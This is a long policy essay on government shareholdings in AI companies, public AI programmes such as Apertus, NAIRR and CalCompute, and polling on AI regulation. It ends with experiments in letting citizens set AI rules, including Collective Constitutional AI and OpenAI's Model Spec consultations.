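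China's special shares are usually 1% stakes in a technology company's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. A single director can't win a vote alone but can see the company's plans and tell it what officials will accept. It is hard to measure how much control this adds, because Chinese regulators can already order companies to remove content or withdraw a product. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has said the stake doesn't affect the app outside China.

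The table compares these terms with those of two proposals from 2026.

| | Share of profits | Votes | Board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, plus warrants | Mostly cast as the board recommends | None | None |
| US Steel | None | None in ordinary votes | One | Moving jobs or headquarters, closing many plants, cutting investment |
| ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary | 1% | 1% | One of three | None that the company has published |
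| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Senator Sanders's fund | 50% | 50% | Half, according to the senator | In effect, over anything that needs a majority vote |

### The proposals of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that pieces of AI companies could go to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Five days later, he said he would meet about a dozen executives to discuss the idea.

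On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. The Next Web (2026) says OpenAI would donate the shares to a "public wealth fund", to which other AI companies would also contribute. Tom's Hardware notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would. A person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

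At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the shares would be worth $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would give every American about $6 a year. The goodwill from the offer could be worth much more than that to OpenAI. The offer became public a week before the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone, while the administration still had a say over who could use the model. The timing may be a coincidence, since The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake in 2025.

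As of early December, neither the government nor any frontier developer had announced a signed deal. Attention had shifted to a possible government stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, but EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that Trump had not taken the proposal to the company, and nobody had published a size, price or timetable.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is ten times larger and includes voting rights. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. According to the senator's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google,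 would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage and vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent labour, and others would have expertise in AI safety or fund management. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, and choose between these goals when they conflict, as they often will. For example, delaying a risky model might serve public safety but damage solvency.

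Half the votes would let the commission block any proposal that needs a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an opinion article from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders also promises the government equal representation on each board. Much of the plan's power over AI depends on those seats, because directors can influence releases more directly than shareholders can.

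*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would cost $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. But fast-growing AI companies often pay no dividends, so the fund may have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it covered the whole payment that way, and nothing else changed, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and about 30% after ten. In that case, the plan might not be able to give Americans both the payments and lasting control of the companies.

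The senator's office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the government wouldn't. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the fund halved in value, the payments would halve too, and families who had come to rely on them would feel the loss.

The bill has not passed, and in June Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. A Democratic Congress could reintroduce it but would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Opponents would also argue in court that taking half a company is a seizure of property that requires compensation, regardless of what it is called in the bill.

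### When the regulator is also an owner

A government with shares in an AI company gains when the company does well, including when it avoids an expensive rule. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the media company founder and former mayor of New York, warns that government shareholding would turn the country's regulator into an investor and lead to "cronyism". The conflict would be more direct than the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power while regulating it but drew no income from the industry's profits.

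The incentive grows with the size of the stake. Suppose delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2%. With a 5% stake, the government would lose about $850 million on paper, which is very little compared with its annual spending of around $7 trillion. With a 50% stake, it would lose $8.5 billion. Under the Sanders plan, a strict safety law that cut the whole industry's value by 30% would take about $300 a year from every American, which politicians would find hard to ignore.

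A government with a stake in only one developer would also gain from holding back that developer's rivals. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove much of the reason to favour one of them, but the government would still have a reason to regulate the whole group leniently and to protect it from newcomers.

The US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Unlike tax revenue, share prices react immediately to news about a rule, and a president can take credit when they rise. Primack notes that Trump regularly boasts about Intel's gains. So the political incentive may be stronger than the money alone would suggest.

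Evidence from other industries suggests that the conflict is real. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared how well public and private bodies in the United States, such as power plants and water utilities, complied with clean air and drinking water laws. Publicly owned bodies broke the laws more often and were less likely to face a penalty. Most were local services that a government owned outright, and fining them takes money from local residents. A regulator might be less reluctant to fine a company in which the state has only a small stake.

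Volkswagen is closer to the AI proposals. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, which lets it veto major decisions because company rules require more than 80% to approve them. Wilkins and Tucker count Volkswagen among the firms where public ownership has limited the loss of jobs abroad. But Lower Saxony's premier also sat on the supervisory board while the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests, and his seat neither prevented nor revealed the cheating, which American regulators exposed in 2015. The premier later acknowledged that his office had let Volkswagen check his speech to the state parliament about the scandal before he gave it, which he said was to get the facts right. Germany might well have protected its largest carmaker even without owning any of it.

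Norway's experience is harder to interpret. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist unrelated to the senator, and Schneier argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that the Norwegian wealth fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener, and that dependence on these companies has held back Norway's own climate policy. However, the fund usually owns only a small percentage of each company, so it could hardly have steered them. Norway's dependence on oil comes largely from its 78% tax on oil profits and its majority stake in the oil company Equinor, which a ministry holds separately from the fund.

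A more recent case supports their worry better. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for excluding companies while a commission reviewed them. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies, which had become some of its most valuable holdings.

Supporters of public shareholdings have three main replies to this conflict of interest:

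- **Separate the institutions.** Firewalls between the owner and the regulator would probably help, but the regulators in Konisky and Teodoro's study mostly didn't own the utilities that they treated gently. A president who can dismiss the heads of both bodies could also ignore the separation.
- **Hold non-voting shares.** These stop officials from using ownership to run a company, and they are simple to enforce. They leave the financial conflict exactly as it was, and they give up the public influence that Senator Sanders wants.
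- **Tax the companies instead.** A tax applies to every company by the same rule, so it doesn't give the government favourites. Sanders and Schneier suggest taxing the energy that data centres use or the text that models process. Norway's oil taxes show that a government can become dependent on tax revenue too. But a tax on energy use would bring in money even when share prices fell, so politicians would have less reason to protect those prices.

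### The arguments over public equity

Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, see public equity as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change their workplaces and public debate. They point out that many European and Asian governments own stakes in major companies. They don't defend the way the Trump administration has bought its stakes, with little or no public discussion. A legislature could fix that by deciding in advance which companies the government may invest in, what rights it should seek and who votes the shares.

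Tech Policy Press adds that a limited stake could make AI companies seem more legitimate to people who no longer trust them. That might benefit the companies while giving the public no more than a dividend.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every kind of state ownership, from nationalisation to small equity stakes. He sees markets as a process in which companies try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. He expects that if the government co-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and innovation, competition and free speech would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

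This is a strong argument against putting one public body in charge of half of every leading AI company. A single commission with votes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might well push them towards the same products and safety methods, and a shared mistake would then affect them all. The argument is much weaker against a 5% non-voting stake, because its owner would have no say in the company's decisions. The main danger then is the one in Intel's board papers, that officials demand shares from companies that are in no position to refuse.

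A shareholding can also outlast the government that acquired it. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use the existing stakes for their own goals ahead of the 2028 election. Anyone who designs a golden share should therefore consider how their opponents would use it.

### Four public AI programmes

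Public AI means AI models or computing capacity that public institutions build and run for general use. Sanders and Schneier call their version a "public option", after the proposed government health insurance plan that would compete with private ones. Private AI companies would have to match the public model's standards or lose customers to it.

Their main example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six computing operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 6 × 10^24, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 16 times higher.

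Anyone can download Apertus, inspect its training data and code, and modify it. The developers excluded from the training data websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even where they had collected the pages before the owner objected. They found that Apertus performed about as well on general language tests as Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta released in 2024. Sanders and Schneier accept that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

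The other three programmes provide computing power or money. California's SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. A 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives and other experts is supposed to design it and report by January 2027, but the Act made even this planning depend on later funding.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation and gives American researchers access to computers, data and models. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot started without that money and relied on agencies' existing resources and contributions from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It helps academics who can't afford much computing power, but it can hardly put pressure on the companies that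 contribute to it.

Britain's Sovereign AI fund, chaired by a venture capitalist, has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. That is about a quarter of 1% of US private investment in AI in 2025. Some of the companies also get time on national supercomputers. Sanders and Schneier distinguish public AI from this kind of "sovereign AI", which can spend public money without giving the public control. The fund makes the government a small investor in private companies, so it resembles the government shareholdings as much as it resembles Apertus.

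| | What it offers | Public money | Computing power | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Open language models | 20 million Swiss francs to start the wider research programme, plus computer time | A national supercomputer with over 10,000 AI chips | Two universities and a supercomputing centre |
| CalCompute | A planned computing cluster | None in SB 53 itself | None in SB 53 itself | A consortium would design it |
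| NAIRR pilot | Computing, data and models for researchers | Mostly existing agency budgets | Federal supercomputers and company contributions | The National Science Foundation, with other agencies |
| Sovereign AI fund | Investment and computing for British companies | Up to £500 million | National machines, including one with about 5,400 AI chips | A government unit |

Voters don't control any of these programmes directly. Swiss citizens elect the parliament that funds the universities, but researchers decide how to train Apertus. The model's openness lets the public inspect it far more thoroughly than any private frontier model. It also means nobody could recall the model if it turned out to be harmful.

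### Can a weaker public model discipline private companies?

A public model can limit what private companies charge, even if it is worse than theirs. Suppose an office would pay up to $50 a month for a private model and up to $35 for a public one, and the public one's price is $5. The public model would leave the office $30 better off, so the private company can charge no more than $20 if it wants the office's business. If the public model falls behind until it is worth only $10 to the office, the private company can charge up to $45.

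However, free models already do much of what a public model would do to hold down prices. Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that Chinese and open-source competitors are only a few months behind the leading labs and give their models away. If a free model is worth $40 to the same office, the private company can charge only $10, and adding the public model doesn't change that price. A public model would affect prices mainly for customers who can't or won't use the free alternatives, such as agencies that worry about Chinese software.

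Apertus is more useful as a demonstration that developers can disclose their training data and respect website owners' objections. A regulator can point to it when a company says it can't do these things. The company may reply that they would make a frontier model much weaker, and Apertus is too small to show whether that is true. Public employees who build a model also learn to judge what companies tell them.

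A public model would help least with the most dangerous systems. If a company released a model that could break into hospital computers, attackers would have no reason to use a safer but weaker public model, such as Switzerland's, instead. Only a rule, or a veto inside the company, could stop the release.

A public model doesn't need to be the best to handle everyday government work. An agency that wants to sort letters or summarise claims could choose a public model that it can inspect and run itself, which would also make its threat to leave a private supplier more credible. The same independence is less reassuring in a defence ministry, because if the Pentagon had a good enough model of its own, it could ignore suppliers' limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

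Keeping a public model even moderately close to the frontier would take steady funding. Schneier and Sanders observe that frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear. If a legislature paid for one training run and then stopped funding the work, it would soon own a model that few people want to use.

### Full nationalisation

Some writers on the left think half ownership is too little. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that technology executives can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair to them if they are right about how many livelihoods AI will destroy. It also argues that the case for going further is stronger than most people realise. This is a better answer to the owners' objection than to the public's question of whether the state would run the companies well.

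The best reason for full public ownership is that half ownership leaves private investors who want returns. If a commission voted to delay a profitable model, those investors would constantly oppose it and might sue. A wholly public lab could give up revenue for safety without anyone else's approval. But full ownership would also remove the independent company that might refuse an illegal order, which is a serious drawback if the government itself is the danger.

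Socialists disagree about this too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a "weapon of class war from above", built to cheapen labour, and argues that changing its owner wouldn't change its purpose. That argument is too sweeping, because AI also helps researchers and patients, but the article is right that a government which owned AI companies and paid dividends from them would have its own reasons to welcome automation. Meyerson (2026) recalls the socialist Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part is to socialise it. A state-owned lab that took orders only from the president would fail by that standard.

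Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if financial markets turned against the companies. The companies' research would then move to public laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Waiting for a crash would let the government buy the companies for far less than they cost now. The condition was far from being met in November 2026, when investors were paying very high prices for Anthropic's shares.

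The plan would also bring researchers' salaries in line with civil service pay, and the two accept that some would leave. That could be a serious problem, because they value these companies largely for their scientists and engineers. If most of those people went to Google or abroad, the government would be left with ageing models and too few people able to build new ones.

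## What surveys and elections show about public preferences

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 69% of Americans supported moving half the stock of AI companies into a public fund. A few months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. These results are compatible because people can want more public power over AI without trusting the officials who would use it. It therefore helps to consider separately whether people want more regulation, trust the government to regulate, want a personal say, and support public ownership.

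### More regulation

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether it had done too little, too much or about the right amount. Sixty-eight percent said too little, including 58% of Republicans, while only 8% said too much. In late September, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

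Specific safety rules are even more popular. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported making them submit those systems to independent review before deployment. 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives the government power to block a release.

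British opinion looks similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents, run with the Alan Turing Institute. The interviews took place in November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* In the survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. DIGIT reported that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

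In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently of who was answering, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

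### Trust in government

In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 67% lacked confidence in the government as a regulator of AI, up from 62% in 2024. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 61% in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose from 54% to 74%. Many people therefore seem to be judging the current administration more than government as an institution.

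Pew found that 59% also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose the government, at 53% and 52%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). So many Democrats must distrust this government as a regulator but still prefer it to the companies. Only 9% thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

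The preference for government is weaker when people weigh it against other features of a policy. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, it was only about 3 percentage points, a quarter of the size of the preference for safety. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies to regulate themselves. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and companies.

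"Government" can also mean several different bodies. In a Fox News poll from the second half of 2025, only 11% of voters wanted the president to regulate AI. Men and older voters tended to prefer Congress, and women and younger voters tended to prefer that the industry monitor itself. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide on its development, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% in Britain supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

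These answers fit a legally independent regulator better than they fit the American system of 2026, in which the president's officials decide case by case under an unpublished framework. But none of these polls described that system and asked people what they thought of it.

American and Chinese decisions about AI also affect people who can't vote in either country. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

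### A personal say

In June 2025, 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Only 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 57% felt they had little or none. A year later, Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their health care, and 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses it.

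Wanting control over AI in one's own life is different from wanting democratic control. A hospital could satisfy many of these people by asking before it uses AI on their scans, but that would give voters no influence over which models OpenAI releases. Conversely, a strict licensing law might leave a patient with no more choice than before. The British survey came closer to the question of democratic control when it asked people how far current decisions about AI represent their views and values. Half said they did not feel represented, but they might want a vote, a consultation or different decisions.

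### Public ownership

In an experiment within its question about public ownership, Verasight told half the respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". It told the other half only that "a Senator" had proposed it.

| Answer | "A Senator" | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
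| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Naming Sanders cut total support from 69% to 64%. Each group had about 845 people, so a gap of that size could just barely be due to chance. Support fell further among Republicans, from 59% to 48%, but that comparison is based on fewer people.

The survey began on the day Sanders introduced his bill, so hardly any respondents can have studied the plan. The question didn't mention voting rights or the risk to the payments if share prices fell, and it had no "not sure" option. A person could say yes simply because a share of the profits sounds fair, without supporting government control of the companies. The answers also don't show what people think of a 5% stake like the one OpenAI offered, or of a golden share.

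### How the question changes the answer

Some poll results change little when the question is worded differently. AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, but 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly. Most of the people who chose "not sure" seem to be people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow.

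Support for particular policies looks less solid. Earlier in June, Verasight asked a different sample to tick every policy on a list that they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax-and-dividend plan, got 39.9%, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The list differed from the later set of safety rules, so the comparison with 89% is rough. Still, agreeing with a proposal takes less conviction than picking it from a list. Even in this format, only 8.7% chose doing nothing.

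Support can fall quickly when a poll question mentions a drawback. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50. The first $5 reduced support more than the next $45 did, so people may react to the existence of a cost as much as to its size. Verasight asked about safety rules without mentioning any drawbacks. If it had said that independent review might delay a useful medical model by six months, support would probably have been below 89%, but these data don't show by how much.

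Many people also know little about the subject. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 34% of Americans said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything". Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, the central issue in the fight over pre-emption, and 33% weren't sure. During the June dispute between the government and Anthropic over the company's withdrawn models, Verasight asked which of the two people trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to say. The Pentagon contract dispute involves harder questions, such as what "all lawful uses" permits, so a poll that forced people to take sides on it would be easy to misread.

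Some public views on AI are stable even though people know little about it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their views on AI's likely impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Those views were about as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. Opinion can still change when an issue affects people locally, and opposition to data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the interviews.

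### Support, priority and the 2026 midterms

A popular AI rule may win candidates few votes. AP-NORC's poll let people rate every goal as very important, and most gave that rating to protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as well as to controlling AI. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* notes that inflation regularly tops lists of voters' concerns.

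Suppose 81% of voters want officials to be able to block dangerous models, but only 3% would change their vote over the issue, and that 3% splits the same way as voters overall. A candidate who opposes this power would lose 2.4% of voters and gain 0.6%. The net loss would matter in a close race but rarely otherwise, and a large donation from an AI investor might make up for it.

The November 2026 elections provide some evidence of how people act on their views about AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the surveys, in which concern about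 AI is widespread but other issues usually come first.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion on AI than the national election result. A ballot measure covers one subject, whereas people voting for a member of Congress also consider prices, immigration and the president. But people may vote against a data centre because they are concerned about noise, water or electricity, and they may have no view on who should approve the AI models that run in it.

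Campaign spending was a more direct test of the industry's influence. Donors to Leading the Future, the best-known pro-industry network, include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. In its November analysis, Transformer concluded that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. This suggests that money alone couldn't secure a Congress friendly to the industry. The results are weaker evidence that voters rewarded safety policies, because campaign groups choose which races to enter, and any group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well in a good year for Democrats.

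Elections can change AI policy even when AI didn't decide the outcome. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

### Choosing between the three roles

Surveys and elections give politicians a mandate for some oversight of AI. Majorities in both American parties want it, British respondents agree, and several pollsters have found the same result. The mandate plausibly includes the power to stop dangerous systems, although support might fall once people heard about the trade-offs.

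The same evidence can't show whether people would rather have the government as a regulator, a customer or a partner, because Verasight's respondents could support several arrangements at once. Since 81% backed a power to block releases and 69% backed the stock transfer, at least half must have backed both. Nobody reminded them of the conflict of interest between the two. If reminded, some might stop supporting the stock transfer, others might want a more independent regulator, and others might accept the conflict.

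A better survey could offer all three roles, state the main drawback of each and make people choose. Even then, most would be choosing within a minute or two between arrangements they had just learned about. To find out what they would want after studying the alternatives, researchers would need to give a group of citizens time, evidence and people to argue with.

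## Experiments in letting citizens set rules for AI

Since 2023, AI companies, universities and Taiwan's government have asked groups of ordinary people to help set rules for AI. Organisers recruit participants, ideally by inviting people at random and then choosing among the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex and region. They give participants information, which outside experts may have checked for balance. Participants then discuss the question, vote on proposals, or both. Someone combines their views into a result, for example by counting votes or writing a joint statement. The result goes to whoever can act on it, and participants have real power only if that person or body has to take it seriously.

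### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a chatbot on principles that came from the public. Anthropic already used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers, picks the one that better fits a written principle, and learns from those choices. The list of principles is called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced the company's list with a public one.

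A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They started with 21 statements from the researchers, contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. They voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them.

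The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot couldn't report anything. An AI agent with an email account can, so a question that seemed irrelevant in 2023 would now be one of the more important to ask.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would get into the constitution. The researchers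 chose that cut-off because it gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. They rated the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin that implies they would choose it in about 53%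 of comparisons.

The public model's answers to political questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less closely than the standard model's did, for every political group the researchers compared. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their views, so a close match with public opinion doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows the public's rules.

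*Collective Constitutional AI* shows that public input needn't make a model less capable. It doesn't show that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct test of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any particular principle. The constitution also had no rule for conflicts between principles, which left the hardest questions to the model.

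*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, because the scoring gave the smaller group considerable power to keep a statement out. But the scoring did little to protect minorities too small or scattered to form a group. If blind people made up 2% of each group and all rejected a statement, its score would hardly change.

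The public model was an experiment. Anthropic did not adopt the model's whole constitution, but said in March 2024 that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The Collective Intelligence Project has since started its own international consultations on AI.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding AI's rules democratically, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one winning team produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccines, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But in every session a small group felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and they were outvoted.

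Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which makes a single consultation an unreliable basis for a lasting rule. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team from the news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions in Philippine languages because speech-recognition software handled those languages badly.

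OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In its later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each judged five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

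That figure is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it seems. The AI that did the ranking had learned from earlier data on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched participants' rankings even where the Model Spec was unclear. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants never had to weigh one principle against another.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's AI news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Despite substantial support from participants, OpenAI refused to let the models tailor more political content to particular people, because someone could use this to target individual voters on a large scale. It postponed a decision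 on allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported.

The company may well have been right to refuse on political targeting. A person judging one message at a time has little reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. But the same company ran the consultation, judged the objections and made the decision, and it didn't check with participants that the final changes reflected what they meant.

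According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from across the company approve the final text, and public feedback is one source of changes. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it would be less likely to accept public proposals about its higher-ranking rules. The public therefore has more influence over default behaviour, which users can often change themselves, than over the rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override.

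### Stanford's forums with AI companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called deliberative polling. The lab surveys a sample of the public, gives participants balanced briefing material, and has them talk in small groups and question experts. It then surveys them again. Ideally, a control group answers the same surveys without taking part, to show whether opinions would have changed anyway.

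Meta has sponsored several of these forums. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in one on bullying in virtual worlds, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, and Meta's first forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants. In November 2025, Meta and other companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash, consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. The main questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Stanford plans a 2026 forum with more companies.

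Having several sponsors makes it harder for one company to pick a question that makes its own product look good. But all of them sell or use AI agents, and neither main question is about whether companies should hold off building some kinds of agent. Meta describes the result as "considered feedback", which does not commit anyone to act on it. The companies could show that a forum had made a difference by publishing their plans beforehand and saying afterwards which ones they had changed.

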